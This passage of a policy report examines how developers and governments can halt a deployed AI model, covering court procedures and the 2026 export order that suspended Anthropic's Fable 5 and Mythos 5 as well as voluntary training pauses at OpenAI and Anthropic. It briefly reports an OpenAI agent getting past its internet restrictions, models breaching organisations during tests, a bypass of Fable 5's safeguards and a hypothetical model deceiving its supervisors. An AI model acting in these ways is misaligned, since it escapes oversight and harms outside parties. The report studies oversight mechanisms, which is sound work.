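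Even with a good contract, Tarn would have to explain those results to a judge who may know nothing about AI. The operator would ask why Tarn sold the model and whether Tarn had stopped using it. Tarn might also have to promise to cover the operator's losses if the judge later decided the injunction was wrong. Google got its injunction over a weekend, but its contracts named the right court and the penalties it faced were plainly unreasonable. Tarn would need to prepare its evidence and hire lawyers in the operator's country before an emergency.

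A court can sometimes appoint a director to a company, as the Dutch Enterprise Chamber did at Nexperia. The Chamber must have valid reasons to doubt that the company is being run properly. The procedure applies to Dutch companies, and only certain parties, including the company itself and large shareholders, can start it. A developer with a Dutch subsidiary or joint venture might find it useful if local managers were hiding test results or ignoring the board.

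Delaware's equivalent is narrower. A shareholder can ask the court to appoint a custodian, who runs the company under its supervision, if the directors are deadlocked, the shareholders cannot break the deadlock and the business faces irreparable harm. Harm to the public doesn't count by itself, so the shareholder would have to argue that the model could ruin the company through lawsuits or lost customers.

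Anthropic's trust could make better use of a different Delaware procedure. If it replaced its four directors and the old ones refused to leave, it could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who was on the board. The trustees would only have to prove that the charter let them replace the directors and that they had followed the rules, so the judge would not need to decide whether the model was dangerous. These cases are usually fast for litigation but often still take weeks or months. In the meantime, the judge might bar the company from making unusual decisions, and each side would probably argue that the other's position on the halt was unusual.

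OpenAI's nonprofit could sue to enforce its contract with the PBC if managers ignored the safety committee. It would have to prove that the contract gave the committee the power it had tried to use, which is easier for a release than for a training run. It could also ask the California or Delaware attorney general for help. The nonprofit's board, which largely overlaps with the PBC's, would have to agree to either step.

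A developer might get a faster result by giving its evidence to a government that already has power over the partner. The telecoms operator, for example, needs a licence from its own government to operate. If officials there believed the test results, they could probably get the model switched off sooner than Tarn could win a lawsuit. But they might instead decide that a model capable of deceiving its supervisors was worth keeping for their intelligence service.

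## What the halts of 2026 showed

The best-documented halt of an AI model so far began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered restrictions on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for customers everywhere within about five hours. Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause some of their own training and testing. These pauses mostly affected work inside the companies, where outsiders could see very little.

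### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

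Amazon, a cloud partner of Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), based largely on unnamed sources, says Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night and shared a report on its findings. At least five other companies also called. On Friday morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but would not describe the threat; Anthropic left them up.

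The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Dario Amodei. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person". According to Reuters (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

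Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It said the flaws Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

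Anthropic's headquarters therefore carried out a halt it had refused to make voluntarily a few hours earlier. The episode is good evidence of how quickly headquarters could stop a model already on sale, but little evidence of how readily the people responsible for its safety decisions would order a halt themselves.

### Why everyone lost access

The usual account is roughly right: the order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Formally, the order imposed a licence requirement, though Anthropic could hardly have obtained a licence on a Friday night. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the term "foreign person" also excludes foreigners who are lawful residents of the United States. But the order covered every destination abroad, so Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence to serve an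 American customer in Paris.

Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked connections from abroad, but that would not have excluded a French engineer working in Texas.

This is the company's own explanation, but events two weeks later support it. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted those organisations' foreign employees from the licence requirement. Mythos 5 came back because the government relaxed the rule, so nobody had to find a way to check nationality. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few American organisations that promised to exclude their foreign staff, but it would have struggled to arrange that in one evening.

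The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States, until the 26 June letter exempted them for Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably had to work on the safeguards for two weeks without some of the people who knew them best. A government that wants a developer to fix a model quickly might do well to exempt the developer's engineers from such an order.

Anthropic was able to keep selling its other models, including Opus 4.8, so customers who had been using Fable 5 for three days could go back to what they had used the week before. Fable 5 itself did not stop completely either. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new safeguard for it, and researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new versions. Those tests would have required a running copy of the model, or at least of the software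 around it.

### How the partners' copies stopped

Customers could buy Fable 5 from Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it on Bedrock from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm. Anthropic has to ask Amazon to stop a model on Bedrock. Amazon also sold Fable 5 through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while Amazon handles the billing (AWS, 2026). Anthropic could presumably stop that service without Amazon's help.

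Amazon posted its notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, four hours and five minutes after the order arrived. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of the notice, shows that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Axios reports that users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

| Where customers used Fable 5 | Evidence that it stopped | When |
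|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | Anthropic's statement; Axios' account | By about 10 p.m. on 12 June |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's status notice | Notice at 9:26 p.m. on 12 June |
| GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant | GitHub's notice | 12 June, hour unknown |
| Google Cloud | Anthropic's later promise to restore it | Unknown |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's later promise to restore it | Unknown |

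GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, told customers that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot that day, following Anthropic's announcement. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch on 9 June but have no entry for the suspension in the rest of the month. The model must have been unavailable there by 30 June, because Anthropic promised that day to bring it back. Amazon's and GitHub's copies therefore stopped on the same evening, but the public evidence does not establish when Google's or Foundry's did. A status notice records when a company announced a change, which may differ by minutes or hours from when the last machine stopped serving the model.

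Amazon was worried enough to call the government on Thursday night, before the order, but its notice dates the interruption on Bedrock to Friday night, after Anthropic had asked it to act. Apparently it kept selling the model for a day after the call. It may have thought that it had no contractual right to stop, or that stopping alone would achieve little while Anthropic and others still offered the same model.

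Anthropic's request to Amazon is the clearest public example of a developer getting a cloud partner to stop a model abroad. Both companies are American, and Amazon cut off the service in Sweden the same evening. But the notice tied the request to a government order, and Amazon had a strong legal reason to cooperate, since a company that knowingly helps with an unlicensed export can face penalties. Amazon would probably also have agreed if Anthropic had said on its own initiative that Fable 5 was dangerous, though Amazon's lawyers might have wanted to discuss notice periods and refunds first.

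The order also made suspending service under the European contracts easier, because it fits Anthropic Ireland's right to suspend for illegality better than a worrying test result would.

A data-retention requirement also made Fable 5 easier to halt. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to detect misuse, and AWS warned Bedrock customers that this data would leave Amazon's security boundary. An isolated government network could not easily meet that requirement, so there may have been no copies on such networks to stop. Nobody has reported a national operator with its own copy either.

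### What ended the suspension

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the models went offline over a weakness that the government's own testers did not consider typical of the safeguards as a whole.

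According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts 18 days offline.

Anthropic announced that its own services would return on 1 July and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, got an answer from Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock at 3:50 p.m. Japan time that day, before 3 a.m. in Washington. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model was listed as active in five regions, up from two before the suspension. Requests sent through an option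 that spreads them across regions worldwide still produced errors.

Such a fast return suggests that Amazon had kept the model weights and only refused requests to use the model. That was a sensible way to carry out a temporary order, and it let Amazon's customers resume work within hours. But for 18 days, a working copy of a model that officials considered a security threat very likely stayed on Amazon's machines, with Amazon's controls keeping people from using it. A developer that feared someone inside its cloud partner might steal or restart a model would have to ask the partner to delete the weights and find a way to confirm the deletion.

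### Whether access to a model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department sends to a single company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, and that this one had no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said that the government had evaluated the risks itself, in another part of the department.

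Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it require licences when goods or technology might reach military-intelligence users in specified countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that these countries include China and Russia, and that nobody had used the regulation to require licences for every foreign person worldwide.

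A more basic objection is that using Fable 5 remotely is not an export, because the user receives an answer while the weights stay where they are. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. Harvard Law Review adds that under the department's own 2016 rule, a potential opportunity to obtain technology does not count as releasing it.

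The government's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. Distillation also does little to explain why a hospital in Canada needed a licence. The objection about remote access would not protect someone who sent the weights abroad, because the weights are much more plausibly technology in the ordinary legal sense.

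One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. It used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, and on 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which must have made the case much less urgent. Anthropic had chosen to comply and negotiate. Even a developer with a decent legal argument may prefer that course, because its model would stay off during the lawsuit and it would be suing a department whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

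The government seems to expect the threat to work again. Since 2 June, an executive order had provided for a voluntary system in which developers could show officials their models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer take part, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't take part.

### The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic chose

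OpenAI's first large pause followed the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. The pause covered the part meant to prepare models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

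A second, wider pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped one training run after an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. Within days it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as running those models with tools (other software through which a model can act). The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to earlier incidents.

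OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether training has resumed. The announcement's wording, which covered running the most capable models with tools, could also include paid services, but press reports treated the pause as one in training.

Anthropic stopped a narrower range of work after its models breached three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The safety warning to investors in its stock-market filing makes it harder for shareholders to complain about a future pause, but does not commit Anthropic to one.

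| Halt | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Service to customers; use by foreign staff | Other Claude models; safeguard work | Any customer |
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Other work | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic, announced in August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Other training; service | Mainly Anthropic |
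| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Probably service to customers | Mainly OpenAI |

It is also unclear who inside each company made these decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and may have been involved, but managers would not have needed an order from it to act after seeing their agents attack another company.

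### Ordered halts and chosen halts

Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked it to on Friday morning, but it did by Friday night, once it was legally required to. An order also spares a developer some arguments with its partners and customers, since none of them can accuse it of overreacting. But the government chose, for its own reasons, to stop access by foreigners. Under the letter, Anthropic could still have lawfully trained its next model on American machines with American staff.

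The companies stopped training and testing, which earn no money directly, and mostly kept serving their customers. It is partly fair to say that they paused what was cheapest to pause, but the incidents had also happened during training and testing, so it made sense to stop those activities. Taking an older, safer model away from customers would not have helped.

Nobody outside the companies can say how quickly the voluntary pauses took effect. Anthropic's statement on Fable 5 gives the minute the order arrived, and thousands of users could see when the model stopped answering. OpenAI announced its August pause without giving outsiders a comparable way to time it. If a few runs had continued for another weekend, the public would probably never have known. The suppliers of the machines might notice a drop in electricity use, but not if the developer moved the chips to other work, which it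 would have good reason to do because it still had to pay for them.

A training pause also requires less from other companies, since the developer's own engineers can carry it out. The August and September pauses are therefore decent evidence that headquarters can stop its own work, but they show little about its power over partners. Even inside the companies, the pauses were a mild test because staff had seen the incidents themselves, kept their jobs, and at first could expect to return to work within weeks.

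It is encouraging that no cloud partner or national affiliate is known to have refused or delayed any of these halts. However, almost everything known about the halts comes from the companies, which would have little reason to disclose a partner's reluctance. The known partners in the June halt were also American companies subject to the same government, and the halt was short. An affiliate with its own copy of the model, its own customers and a government that disliked the order would have been a much harder test, but none of the 2026 halts involved one.

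The June halt is still somewhat encouraging for Tarn, whose committee wants everything off by the evening. Anthropic and Amazon turned off a service spread across several continents about that quickly. Tarn's cloud partner could plausibly do the same if the contract were clear and someone senior could be reached. But even an order like Lutnick's would leave the copy in Shanghai running.
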